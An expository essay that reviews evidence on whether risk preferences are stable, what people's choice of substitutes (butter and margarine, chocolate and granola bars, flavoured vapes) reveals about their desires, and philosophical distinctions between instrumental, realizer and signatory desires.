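Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, brought together 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents from 33 long-running surveys. They separated error from real change by looking at how the retest correlation falls as the gap between interviews grows. In their model, the correlation after t years is

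reliability × (1 − c × (1 − sᵗ))

where c is the share of the real differences between people that comes from things that can change, and s is how stable that share is from one year to the next. Suppose the reliability is 0.6, c is 0.5 and s is 0.8. The model then predicts a correlation of 0.54 after one year, 0.40 after five and 0.30 after twenty. If c were 0, the correlation would stay at 0.6 however long the researchers waited. Error lowers the correlation from the start, whereas real change lowers it gradually. The method has a limit, because a mood that passes within weeks looks like error when the interviews are a year apart.

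The measures were of three kinds:

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with others of its kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "Are you willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported habits | Alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Tasks | Share of risky lotteries chosen | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Real change followed a similar course for all three kinds of measure, so the low retest correlations of tasks come mainly from measurement error. Tasks were even less reliable than mood questionnaires. On a typical task, people with perfectly stable preferences would produce a retest correlation close to 0.2 between two rounds of gambles, so a correlation that low does not show that preferences changed. Self-ratings were nearly as stable as major personality traits, and were most stable in middle age.

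People's reports of their habits can be reliable for reasons other than their attitude to risk. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, the highest of any habit, but people also keep smoking because they are addicted. Reports of risky driving depend partly on whether people own a car.

The measures also correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.17 on average across all pairs. The average was 0.15 between self-ratings and tasks, and 0.06 between self-ratings and reported habits. Measurement error lowers these correlations, and a standard correction divides each one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This gives 0.15 ÷ √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.38, for self-ratings and tasks, and about 0.10 for self-ratings and habits. These figures are rough because they pool very different questions, but they are far below the correlation of 1 expected if every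 measure captured the same trait. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed. The question of whether risk preferences are stable may therefore have no single answer. For example, someone can see herself as cautious and habitually drive fast for years, yet have no settled way of choosing between lotteries.

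### Eight years in rural Paraguay

Most retest studies follow people in rich countries, often students. Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring time and risk preferences*, found that individual attitudes to risk and delay were remarkably stable, but they retested 53 Dutch students after five to ten weeks. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, used data from interviews and games with villagers in Paraguay between 2002 and 2010.

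In 2002 the villagers chose how much real money to bet on the roll of a die, up to about two-thirds of a day's wages. In 2007 and 2009 they made hypothetical choices between a certain amount and a series of gambles. The correlation between the 2002 bets and the 2007 choices was 0.07 among 140 people. The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 choices, which used the same questions, was −0.06 among 49 people. Earlier studies with at least 100 participants had found correlations between 0.13 and 0.55.

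Many villagers probably misunderstood the gambles. One question offered a choice between 50,000 guaraníes for certain and an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. The gamble cannot pay less than the certain sum, yet 19 per cent turned it down in 2007 and 27 per cent in 2009, after hearing a second explanation. If an equal number chose the gamble without understanding it, roughly 40 to 50 per cent were guessing. But leaving out everyone who turned the gamble down did not raise the correlations, so confusion on that question cannot fully explain why they were low.

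Chuang and Schechter describe the result for risk as a fairly precise zero, but with samples of this size, both figures are compatible with true correlations as high as about 0.23. Two different risk tasks correlate at only about 0.20 on average when people do them in the same round of a survey. The comparison between 2002 and 2007 is therefore what one might see if nobody's attitude to risk had changed, but because the measures are so noisy, it is equally compatible with a great deal of change.

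Answers to simple questions about trust were more stable. When villagers were asked how many people in their village they trusted, the correlation between their earlier and later answers was 0.53 over two years and 0.44 over eight, though only 0.14 between 2002 and 2007. The correlations did not decline steadily over longer periods, which suggests that error, rather than events, caused most of the variation. Trust is also partly a belief about one's neighbours, so answers may have been stable because the village changed little.

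Lost income, theft and illness had little consistent effect on how people played the games or answered the survey, except that people whose households had suffered illness gave less away in the games. Past experience of the games seemed to matter more. One man handed over all his money in a trust game in 2002, and his partner kept it all. Five years later he told one of the researchers that he had learned his lesson. People who had got more back from their partners in 2002 generally gave more in 2007, but they did not give more gifts outside the games. They had probably learned how their neighbours play rather than become more generous.

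### Two studies of the pandemic

A shock that hits everyone at once gives researchers a known date on which preferences might have changed. In March 2020 the Netherlands went from ten confirmed cases of COVID-19 to a lockdown. Every day that month and again in December, Goossens and Knoef (2025), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, asked people aged 40 to 70 to divide €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment, varying the interest rate and the odds of receiving the later one.

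People who answered on days when hospital admissions were rising faster were more cautious and more patient. When the daily growth in admissions was 73 percentage points higher, the typical respondent discounted the future by 0.8 per cent a year instead of 2.3 per cent. The averages for March and December were almost identical, so comparing only those two months would have shown no change.

The survey ran daily, but each person answered at most twice, giving 2,020 sets of answers from March and 246 from December. The daily pattern therefore mostly compares different people. When Goossens and Knoef looked at changes within the same person, the estimates pointed in the same direction, but none was statistically significant. With so few repeated answers, this neither confirms nor refutes the daily effect. Answers to simpler questions about risk and patience in the same survey showed no relation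 to admissions. Goossens and Knoef think these questions were too coarse to detect the effect, but the effect may also depend on the method.

Even if people did respond to the news, their preferences may not have changed. Goossens and Knoef suggest that fear made people more cautious and that uncertainty made them save more. Fear could alter how someone ranks a safe payment and a risky one. But a person whose preferences had not changed would also save more if she now thought she might need the money. Goossens and Knoef ruled out some changes in belief and circumstance, since respondents did not revise how long they expected to live and the results were similar among people whose income stayed the same. But they had no daily data on whether respondents expected to keep their jobs.

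In Guatemala the pandemic seems to have had the opposite effect on attitudes to risk. Castillo and Hernandez (2025), in *Persistence of Individual and Social Preferences in Rural Settings*, interviewed the heads of 1,262 farming households in late 2019 and again in mid-2020, mid-2021 and mid-2022. Their average willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 4.54 to about 6.4 in 2020 and 2021, then fell to 4.97 in 2022. The rise was about twice as large among poor households. Distrust of other people, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 2.99 to about 3.5 and stayed there.

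These interviews followed the same households throughout, which the Dutch survey mostly did not. But the pandemic reached every household, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The interviewers also switched from visiting people in 2019 to phoning them afterwards. The switch cannot easily explain the rise in willingness to take risks, which had nearly disappeared by 2022 although the interviewers were still using the phone. It could more easily explain the rise in distrust, which began with the phone calls and lasted as long as they did. However, distrust rose more in 2020 in places with more recorded infections, which is some evidence against this explanation. Households also dropped out, leaving 1,262 of the original 2,142, though the results were similar when Castillo and Hernandez included everyone they had reached in each round.

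The wording of the scale also matters, because people at its distrustful end agreed that "you should almost always be very cautious" with others. During an epidemic, a farmer can come to agree with that because his neighbours might infect him, even if he likes and values them as much as before. His willingness to take risks may also have risen because the safe options had gone. For example, when the road to the usual market is closed, even a cautious farmer may have to take a chance on another buyer.

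Results from other disasters are equally mixed. In the studies that Chuang and Schechter reviewed, earthquakes, floods and similar events made people more cautious in some places, made them less cautious in others, and had no effect elsewhere. Most of these studies had no measurements from before the disaster and no good comparison group.

### After a wedding, a divorce or a birth

Personal events happen to different people at different times, so researchers can compare people whose lives have just changed with people whose lives have not. In *Personal Life Events and the Stability of Preferences*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) gave 4,282 Dutch adults questions about themselves and tasks with real money. They used official registers to identify who had recently married, divorced or become a parent. They compared people who had married in 2019, for example, with people who had been married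 for more than three years, because those who marry may differ from those who never do.

Newly married people gave away about €4.60 more of an €80 prize to someone who had won nothing, but did not describe themselves as more altruistic. People who had divorced in 2019 chose risky lotteries less often, but did not rate themselves as less willing to take risks. New parents chose risky lotteries more often in one task but not in another. The differences appeared only for events in the year before the survey, except for a weaker effect among people who had divorced in 2018.

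Few participants had experienced these events recently. In 2019, 64 married, 61 had a first child and 21 divorced. The study also made 72 comparisons, covering three events, three years and eight measures. Three or four of these should look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by luck alone, and five did. The result for divorce and lotteries is strong enough that it is unlikely to be luck, but it rests on 21 people. Bokern and colleagues also measured everyone's preferences only once, so they could not see whether anyone's preferences changed.

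Studies that followed people over time found a different pattern for parents. In Germany, men and women rated themselves less willing to take risks even before their first child was born, and returned to their earlier ratings some years later. Australian parents' ratings also fell temporarily. These studies are better evidence of a change within a person, but they used only self-ratings. The German parents did not move into safer jobs. Someone with a newborn may call herself cautious because her circumstances have changed and she has more to lose.

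Behaviour alone can be even more misleading. One German study found that married people held riskier investments than single people, though they said they were less willing to take risks. A second income would explain this, since a couple can better afford a loss.

### Old brands in a new town

Grocery purchases offer evidence of stability that doesn't depend on how well people understand a lottery. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), the economists Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow studied Americans who had moved between states. Leading brands often differ between regions, and movers see the same shelves, prices and advertisements as their new neighbours. If they still buy differently from those neighbours, the difference must come from something they brought with them.

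On average, movers closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the buying habits of their old and new states soon after they arrived. The rest of the gap took more than twenty years to shrink by half. Suppose a brand of coffee has 70 per cent of the market in one state and 20 per cent in another. People who moved from the first state to the second would buy it about 40 per cent of the time soon after the move, and about 30 per cent of the time two decades later.

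The immediate change is weak evidence about her taste, because prices and availability changed on the same day. The slower change is better evidence of a lasting preference, but it could have several sources. She may like the flavour she grew up with, buy out of habit, or believe the familiar brand is better without having given the local one a fair trial. If the last is true, a single blind tasting might change what she buys, which twenty years of living among people who drink the other brand had only partly done.

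### A new route to work

A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 closed some stations for two days but left others open, so some commuters had to find another way to work while others could travel as usual. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems tracked both groups through their electronic travel cards in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2017). About one in twenty of the disrupted commuters kept using a new route after the strike.

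Their choices changed for good after two days, but their preferences may not have changed. A commuter mostly wants to get to work quickly and in reasonable comfort, and she can want exactly that before and after the strike. Suppose her usual journey takes 32 minutes and she has always assumed that the alternative takes 35. The strike forces her to try it, and it takes 28. She then switches because she has learned that the alternative is shorter, and she preferred shorter journeys all along.

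The Underground map gives some support to this explanation. It distorts distances to make the network easier to read, so a route that looks long on the map can be short in reality. Commuters were more likely to change their route for good in areas where the map was more distorted, which is what we would expect if they had been relying on it. There is no obvious reason why changes in taste would be more common in those areas. Some people may still have switched because they discovered that they enjoyed walking through a park, and travel records cannot distinguish them from people who found a faster train. But even these people might say that they had always liked parks and had only learned that there was one on the way.

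## What people accept in place of what they wanted

When the 2014 strike closed their stations, London commuters took other routes to work, and most went back to their old routes afterwards. The other routes were substitutes, options that people take in place of the ones they wanted because they serve some of the same purposes. A person's substitute may not reveal all her reasons for wanting the original. Someone who takes tea when the coffee runs out may have wanted only something hot, or she may still want coffee after drinking the tea.

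### Butter, margarine and the price of both

Economists look for substitutes by checking how sales of one good change when the price of another changes. The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in sales of the first good divided by the percentage change in the price of the second. If the price of butter rises by 10 per cent and people then buy 3 per cent more margarine, the elasticity is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. Goods with a positive elasticity are substitutes, while those with a negative one are complements, like printers and ink. When the price of printers rises, people who put off buying one also buy less ink.

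When the price of butter rises, butter becomes a worse bargain compared with margarine (the substitution effect), and a shopper's money buys less overall (the income effect). Suppose she spends £10 a month on four packs of butter at £2 and two tubs of margarine at £1. If butter goes up to £3, the same basket costs £14. To separate the two effects, economists imagine that someone gives her the missing £4. She could then buy what she bought before, but she buys three packs of butter and five tubs of margarine instead. The three extra tubs are the substitution effect.

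Nobody actually gives her the £4. She might make do with two packs of butter and four tubs of margarine. Her margarine purchases then double after a 50 per cent rise in the price of butter, so her elasticity is 100 ÷ 50 = 2. Or she might refuse to go below three packs of butter, which leaves £1 for a single tub of margarine. Her elasticity is then −50 ÷ 50 = −1, and an economist would record butter and margarine as complements, even though she would happily have swapped one for the other with the extra money.

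*Inconsistent evidence for price substitution between butter and margarine*, by Mendez, Peacock and Stevenson, discusses a 2020 meta-analysis by Auer and Papies of 7,264 cross-price elasticities. The average was 0.26 and the median 0.10, so a 10 per cent price rise for one brand typically raises a rival's sales by 1 per cent. A low elasticity doesn't prove that customers are loyal, because those who leave one brand may switch to many different ones.

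Even these figures may be too high. Among goods that the original researchers regarded as substitutes, far more estimates lie just above zero than just below it. This pattern would fit a tendency to drop or rework negative results, which have the "wrong" sign for substitutes, though some statistical models also assume from the start that rival products are substitutes. Negative estimates are fairly common when researchers do report them. *Anomalies in Estimates of Cross-Price Elasticities for Marketing Mix Models*, which covers 127 brands of everyday goods, found that about 18 per cent of 732 estimates were negative. In about 40 per cent of pairs, one brand looked like a substitute for the other but not the other way round.

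Margarine's makers created it to replace butter, so the two should be an easy case of substitution. Mendez and colleagues found 51 estimates in 18 studies. When butter became more expensive, people bought more margarine in 65 per cent of the estimates. When margarine became more expensive, people bought more butter in only 52 per cent, about what would be expected by chance.

Two goods with the same purpose might not show up as substitutes for several reasons. Households may hold their spending on spreads constant, like the shopper who would not go below three packs. The two goods may also attract different people. In a Canadian survey from the 1990s, 23 per cent of people never used butter and 13 per cent never used margarine, so a rise in the price of butter would have sent more people to something they already used. Shops also don't set prices at random. If a supermarket discounts butter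 every December, when people bake, margarine may sell well when butter is cheap, and the two will look like complements.

Or one good may do a job that the other can't. The economist Kris De Jaegher gives the example of mobile phones and landlines. If landlines become more expensive, people use their mobiles at home. But people can't take a landline out with them, so if mobiles become more expensive, they don't buy more landline calls and may even buy fewer.

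Mendez and colleagues guess that complicated behaviour explains slightly more of the inconsistency than faulty methods do. Many of the studies don't report how uncertain their estimates are, so it seems hard to do much better than guess.

### Wanting what is in the food

De Jaegher's example depends on the idea that people want to make calls, at home or outside, and don't care about telephones as such. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster based a theory of demand on this idea. In his model, people want characteristics, and goods are bundles of them. LibreTexts' *Lancaster's (1966) Characteristics Model* uses the example of orange juice, which people buy for things like its vitamin C, its potassium and its sweet, tart taste. In its simplest form, the value of a good x is

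U(x) = Σ wₖ aₖ(x)

where aₖ(x) is the amount of characteristic k in the good, and wₖ is the weight the person gives that characteristic. Suppose a woman cares about two things in a snack, with a weight of 3 on sweetness and 2 on how filling it is:

| Food | Sweetness | Filling | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 8 | 3 | 24 + 6 = 30 |
| Biscuits | 6 | 4 | 18 + 8 = 26 |
| Granola bar | 4 | 8 | 12 + 16 = 28 |

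She buys chocolate until the shop runs out, switches to the granola bar, and returns to chocolate when it is back in stock. Her purchases change twice, but her weights stay at 3 and 2. She passes over the biscuits, even though they are more like chocolate on both characteristics, because in this model she chooses the option with the highest total.

An observer who knew what was in each food could infer from her purchases how much she values sweetness relative to how filling a food is. She takes chocolate over the granola bar, so sweetness must count for more than 1.25 times as much as filling. She takes the granola bar over the biscuits, so sweetness must count for less than twice as much. Without her choice of substitute, the observer would have no upper limit on how much she cares about sweetness.

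This only works if the observer has listed the right characteristics. If the buyer chose the granola bar because it fits in her pocket, the arithmetic would be just as consistent, but the conclusion about sweetness would be wrong.

### The cheap chocolate and the granola bar

Lancaster's model predicts which food a person will take next, and it assumes that the food will give her what its characteristics lead her to expect. Huh, Vosgerau and Morewedge (2016), in *More Similar but Less Satisfying*, tested whether people know which substitute will satisfy a craving. In an online study with 101 participants, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *With Food, Similar Substitutes Are Less Satisfying*, people read about, for example, a Chipotle burrito they couldn't have and two substitutes, a store-brand frozen burrito and KFC fried chicken. They expected the frozen burrito to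 satisfy the craving better, even though they expected to enjoy the chicken more.

Huh's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Consumption*, gives an earlier and fuller account of the laboratory experiments. The desired food was usually Ritter Sport hazelnut chocolate, and the substitutes were a supermarket's own-brand chocolate peanuts and a granola bar. In the first experiment, 29 students imagined craving the Ritter Sport, and 83 per cent preferred the own-brand chocolate as the substitute. In the second, 44 students tasted the Ritter Sport and then chose a substitute to eat. Seventy-three per cent took the own-brand chocolate, and those with the strongest cravings were the most likely to take it. According to the Association for Psychological Science, this preference disappeared when people could taste both substitutes before choosing, so it seems to have been a guess based on similarity.

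The guess was wrong. Huh had 132 students eat a piece of Ritter Sport, followed by 19 grams of one of the three foods. She then gave them a 50-gram bowl of Ritter Sport, told them to eat as much as they liked, and secretly weighed what was left. Students who had eaten the own-brand chocolate took another 20.8 grams on average. Those who had eaten the granola bar took 14.0 grams, about the same as those who had been eating Ritter Sport all along (14.4). The granola bar held about 86 calories and the own-brand chocolate about 100, so a difference in calories can't explain why the granola group ate less. (Thirteen of the students had only come in to shelter from a storm. The result was stronger without them.)

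With another 66 students, Huh tried to separate wanting the chocolate from liking it. To measure wanting, she had them choose between a bar of Ritter Sport and various sums of cash. They valued the bar at $2.07 after the own-brand chocolate and $1.48 after the granola bar. To measure liking, she asked them to pick a smiling or frowning face to show how pleasant the Ritter Sport would be. Neither substitute changed these ratings much. The evidence on wanting is weaker than the gap in dollars suggests, because a comparison of all three groups fell just short of significance.

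Huh's explanation is that people compare a substitute with the food they are missing only when the two are of the same kind. Cheap chocolate reminds them of better chocolate, but nobody judges a granola bar as a failed chocolate. If this is right, the granola bar should lose its advantage when the substitute chocolate is as good as the original. In the last experiment, 142 people in Pittsburgh tasted Hershey's almond chocolate, ate 100 calories of one of four substitutes, and then ate as much of the Hershey's as they wanted. Huh had picked the substitutes using ratings from 27 other people. The table shows how much Hershey's they went on to eat:

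| Substitute | About as good as the Hershey's | Worse than the Hershey's |
|---|---|---|
| Another chocolate | 17.7 g | 27.1 g |
| A granola bar | 18.7 g | 20.4 g |

After a good chocolate, people ate about as much Hershey's as after a good granola bar, so the advantage did disappear. The article gives the same condition. But Huh's explanation also requires quality to matter more for chocolate than for granola bars, and chance alone would produce a difference like the one in the table about one time in ten.

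Arens and Hamilton (2016) provide better support in *Why Focusing on the Similarity of Substitutes Leaves a Lot to Be Desired*, where they varied what people paid attention to. Dieters, people listening to songs and people eating snacks in a laboratory wanted the missing item less when they thought about how the substitute differed from it than when they thought about how the two were alike.

These results are hard to explain with Lancaster's model. The model values a chocolate by adding up the values of its characteristics, such as sweetness and texture, so the total doesn't depend on which other chocolate the person has in mind. A theorist could add "worse than the one I wanted" as a characteristic, but adding characteristics after seeing the result risks Broome's emptiness problem, in which a theory predicts nothing because it can fit any choice.

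### Several means to one goal

Goal-systems theory, which the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues set out in 2002, offers a reason why a granola bar can replace chocolate. According to the theory, goals and the means of reaching them form a network in the mind. Several means can lead to the same goal, which is called equifinality, and these means can substitute for one another. Someone who has reached a goal in one way should then feel less need of the other ways, and someone with many ways to reach it should be less attached to any one of them. In 2011 Kruglanski, Pierro and Sheveland reported that the more means people had to reach a goal, the less committed they were to each, although they were more committed to the goal itself.

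The first prediction is much older than the theory. In 1933 Käte Lissner, who worked with Kurt Lewin in Berlin, interrupted people in the middle of a task, gave them a different one to finish, and watched whether they went back to the first. They were less likely to go back if the new task was similar to the old one, and also if it was harder. The similarity finding seems to contradict Huh's, but the difficulty finding may reconcile the two. A similar task that is too easy may, like cheap chocolate, be a poor version of what the person wanted.

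Cravings over longer periods also fit the theory. Chicago Booth's *Dispelling a common marketing mistake* describes research by Xianchi Dai and Ayelet Fishbach, who asked college students about favourite foods from their home towns. Their cravings grew with time unless good substitutes were available, in which case the cravings faded. Dai and Fishbach also asked Jewish participants twice during Passover how much they missed leavened food. Those reminded of matzah, the unleavened bread eaten instead, missed leavened food less as the week went on. Few people think matzah is as good as fresh bread, so Huh's account might lead us to expect the opposite. Perhaps an unfavourable comparison has a strong effect for a few minutes, but people stop making it over a week.

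The theory's explanation of substitution can be circular. If a psychologist decides that two things serve the same goal because people swap them, she can't then use the shared goal to explain the swapping. She needs separate evidence of what the goal is. People also pursue several goals with a single means, and a substitute may not serve them all. A man may eat chocolate because he is hungry, because he is bored and because his colleagues are having some, and an apple at his desk only deals with the hunger.

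### When shops stop selling flavoured vapes

Flavour bans take a favourite product away from a whole population at once. A flavoured vape combines nicotine, a taste and a habit. A vaper who loses it can keep the nicotine and the habit by switching to unflavoured liquid or to smoking.

Six Canadian provinces restricted flavoured vapes from 2020 onwards. *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026) compares sales there with sales in provinces without restrictions. In petrol stations and convenience stores, sales of vapes in fruit and other sweet flavours fell almost to zero, and sales of mint and menthol vapes fell by 97 per cent. Sales of tobacco-flavoured and unflavoured vapes rose by 123 per cent. Cigarette sales were 9.6 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been, or 21.5 per cent higher by a method that better accounts for differences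 between the provinces before the restrictions. Monthly cigarette sales per person still fell in both groups, by 31 per cent in the provinces with restrictions and by 42 per cent in the others.

Davis and colleagues also estimated that, as a result, the average person absorbed roughly 3 to 11 milligrams less nicotine from vapes each month and 5.5 to 11 milligrams more from cigarettes. If these estimates are right, the population gave up the flavours but kept its nicotine intake. However, the vape figures come from shops that make up only about 7 per cent of the market, and the estimated fall in total vape sales could have been due to chance.

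*E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2026) estimates that shops in the United States sold 11 to 15 extra cigarettes for every 0.7-millilitre vape pod they did not sell because of flavour restrictions.

Sales figures don't show who switched. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults*, used surveys from six states with restrictions and many without. By 2023, in the states with restrictions, the share of people aged 18 to 24 who smoked was 3.2 percentage points higher than expected. Smoking did not detectably change among people aged 25 and over.

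However, the expected figure assumes that smoking would have fallen by the same number of points in both groups of states, though it started much lower in the states with restrictions. Smoking fell from 6.7 to 3.8 per cent in those states and from 12.1 to 6.3 per cent elsewhere. If it had fallen by the same proportion in both, the states with restrictions would have ended at about 3.5 per cent, close to the actual 3.8. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that smoking in these states may already have been too low to fall much further. They also found that the increase was larger among young adults who used to vape (8.3 points) than among those who never had (2.2 points), as one would expect if people were switching. The main Canadian estimates avoid the problem of different starting levels because they compare proportional changes.

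Taxes are a more direct test, because they make vaping more expensive without removing any flavour. Davis and colleagues cite a 2023 review of taxes, age limits and advertising rules in which 16 of 18 studies found signs that people treat vapes and cigarettes as substitutes. They also cite a 2025 review in which 15 of 21 studies found that restricting access to vapes increased smoking among young people.

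When flavours are restricted, most vapers don't seem to turn to cigarettes. *Governing E-cigarettes in China* cites research in which 7.8 per cent of young Americans who only vaped switched entirely to smoked tobacco after such restrictions, and 12.5 per cent used more of it. China left tobacco as the standard legal flavour. In surveys reported by newspapers, fewer than 30 per cent of vapers there were willing to accept it. The others commonly hoarded flavoured liquid, bought it illegally or went back to cigarettes.

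### What an accepted substitute shows

A twenty-year-old woman who vapes mango might switch to cigarettes when shops stop selling the flavor. At current prices, and given what she believes about the alternatives, she prefers cigarettes to anything else she can easily get. The mango may still have mattered to her, but people's choices can't reveal how much they care about a characteristic that every option lacks. She also may not have been after the nicotine, because a cigarette, like the vape, gives her something to do with her hands and a reason to stand outside with her friends.

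Telling these reasons apart takes several substitutes, each sharing something different with the original. A nicotine patch supplies only the drug, while a nicotine-free mango vape supplies the taste, the gesture and the company. If she ignores the patch and is content with the nicotine-free vape once any withdrawal has passed, nicotine matters less to her than the switch to cigarettes suggested. Philosophers also test a desire by asking what the person would accept instead, and their substitutes can be imaginary.

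A person's choice of substitute is partly a prediction of what will satisfy her, and Huh's students predicted badly. To find out whether a substitute has worked, a researcher has to offer the original again and see whether the person still wants it. Even then, a big lunch or an appetite drug could also make someone eat less chocolate, without replacing it. Huh's comparison suggests that fullness wasn't the explanation, because the students who went on to eat more chocolate had already eaten the same weight of food as the granola group, with slightly more calories.

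Refusals are no easier to interpret. A vaper who turns down the tobacco flavour may want fruit for its own sake, may find the legal product badly made, or may know somebody who still sells mango. In that last case, her refusal shows only that she hasn't yet had to do without mango.

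## When a specific desire is an instance of a more general value

A substitute that satisfies someone is a clue to why she wanted the original, but what she wanted can be related to her reason in several ways. Ellen, for example, may want to run every morning for her health, for the sake of being active, or for the sake of a good life. How running is related to her reason affects both what would change her mind and what she would accept instead.

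### What a morning run can be for

If Ellen runs because she thinks it will cause something else she wants, such as a healthy heart, her desire to run is instrumental. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, quotes a chain of such desires from David Hume. A man exercises to keep his health, and he wants his health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain.

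Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, separates means from ends by pointing out that outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. If Ellen cares only about being healthy at seventy, running has no utility of its own. It has higher expected utility than staying in bed only because she believes it improves her chance of good health. If she learned that it made no difference, she would have no reason to prefer it.

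Ellen may instead want to be active. Running is a way of being active, so her desire to run is then a realizer desire, which is a desire for something that would itself amount to getting what the person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which credits Nomy Arpaly, Timothy Schroeder and David Schmidtz with discussing such desires, gives the example of a man who is woken by a drunk in the street and wants to stop himself from yelling. If he is afraid that the drunk will throw rocks at his window, keeping quiet is a means of preventing that. But if he wants to be civil and tolerant, his desire to keep quiet is a realizer desire, because keeping quiet is itself a civil thing to do.

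Yudkowsky's two numbers don't distinguish this relation from the first one. The probability that Ellen will be active if she runs is 1, just as it would be if running were a perfectly reliable means of being active. The relations differ because she couldn't conceivably run without being active, but she could run for years and still fall ill.

A good life is too vague an aim to have obvious means or instances. David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that much practical thinking consists of working out what would count as achieving such an aim, and Henry Richardson later developed this into a theory of how people reason about their ends. Ellen might decide that a good life, for her, includes an hour of hard effort alone each morning. She would then be making her aim more specific rather than identifying something that causes a good life.

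This challenges instrumentalism, which Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines as the doctrine that people can choose their means more or less rationally, but that their ends are neither rational nor irrational. An instrumentalist could reply that Ellen has either discovered a fact about what she wanted all along or replaced a vague end with a new one, which would need no reasoning about ends. This reply is weaker if some specifications of an end are better than others, and some do seem to be. For example, a man who decided that a good life consists of owning the most spoons would seem to have misunderstood what a good life is.

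Running can also be a mere sign of what Ellen wants. Imagine a gene that makes people both long-lived and fond of running. Running would not lengthen her life, but it would be evidence that she has the gene, and she might want to run for that reason. Dealy (2024), in *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, calls this a signatory desire, a term from Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley. In Dealy's example, Tom has texted Judy to ask whether she likes him, and he badly wants her to text back "Yes". The text would not make Judy like him. Nor does Tom want it only to find out how she feels, because even if hackers had made all his messages permanently unreadable, he could still hope that she had sent it. Dealy argues that wanting a sign can give someone a reason to produce it, provided it would still be a sign, but that reasons based on what the person wants for its own sake can override this reason.

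Some desires depend on a condition, as when Ellen wants to run if her sister comes too. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a philosophy blog post, distinguishes this from wanting a combination of two things. If her sister is ill, Ellen's conditional desire is cancelled, and she has nothing to be disappointed about. But if she wanted a run with her sister, the illness has stopped her from getting it.

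Finally, Ellen may have started running to lose weight and come to love it. Her earlier aim explains how she got the desire to run, but it isn't part of what she wants now. The blog post describes an aversion that developed in a similar way. Someone gets a painful headache every time he eats ice cream, and he still dislikes ice cream after learning how to avoid the headaches.

### One desire or two

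If Ellen wants to run only for her health, she may have two desires, one for health and one for running. The philosopher Michael Smith thinks she has only the first. On his view, her desire to run is just her desire for health together with her belief that running will keep her healthy, so the instrumental desire contains the desire it serves. Cox calls this view constitutivism and considers two arguments for it.

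One argument uses the example of Jane, who wants to be healthy and believes that exercise will make her so. If she is fully rational, she must want to exercise, and the simplest explanation of this necessary connection seems to be that her desire to exercise consists of her desire for health, her belief and her rationality. Cox replies that "fully rational" has two meanings. It may mean that Jane follows every principle of rationality. But then wanting to exercise is part of what makes her rational, so her rationality can't also be part of what makes up that desire. Similarly, paying taxes is part of obeying the law, so obeying the law can't be part of paying taxes. Or "fully rational" may mean only that Jane is disposed to follow the principles. But a disposition can fail to operate, so she could be fully rational in this sense and still not want to exercise.

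Cox's preferred argument is that if a desire for health merely caused a separate desire to run, the desire to run should sometimes outlive the desire for health. Cox holds that nobody has observed this. The separate desire might depend on its cause at every moment, but Smith's view does not need this extra assumption. A separate desire would also be redundant, since someone who wants health and thinks that running brings it is already disposed to run.

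It is hard to know what a stray desire would look like. If Ellen still wanted to run after learning that it did nothing for her health, most people would conclude that she had come to like running or had formed a habit. If people explain every surviving desire this way, they will never observe a stray one. Psychologists face a similar problem of interpretation when they make an outcome worthless and watch whether an animal keeps working for it.

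Whether Ellen has one desire or two, other people can only find out what she runs for by observing or asking her. How pleased she is by the thought of running won't settle it. Fehige describes Mary, who is thrilled by a piece of news only because it will help her get other things she cares about. Four conditions look more promising:

- Ellen's desire to run lapses when she stops believing that running serves the value.
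- She accepts an equally good alternative without any sense of loss.
- Once she has the alternative, she no longer wants to run.
- She holds the general value in all conceivable circumstances.

### Correcting the belief

Dealy gives a simple case of the first condition. Joe, who is obsessed with his health, immediately loses his desire to exercise when he stops believing that it is good for him. In Yudkowsky's more elaborate case, someone who wants chocolate picks up his car keys to drive to the supermarket. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he puts the keys down and orders a chocolate pizza.

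If a desire goes away when a belief does, the desire depended on that belief, but its going away doesn't show how. In *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), a man mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and is tempted to eat it. He will presumably stop being tempted when he learns the truth, but his mistake was about what the thing was, not what it would cause. Ellen's desire to run is signatory: she wants to run because she thinks one gene leads to both running and long life, so running would be a sign that she has it. If she learns that there is no such gene, she loses that reason for wanting to run, although she never thought running would lengthen her life.

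Some desires pass this test without serving the value at all. Ellen might love running for itself, but lose that love if she stopped thinking of running as healthy. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* calls this a contingent desire. The discussion below the post suggests how to recognise one. A man wants a peach because he thinks it will be his last for months, and he eats it. Days later he learns that peaches are plentiful. He might have wanted the peach less if he had known, but he still got what he wanted. Ellen could look back on her running in the same way. She should feel that she wasted her time if she ran only for her health and it didn't help, but if she loved running, she got what she wanted from it, even if she no longer wants to run.

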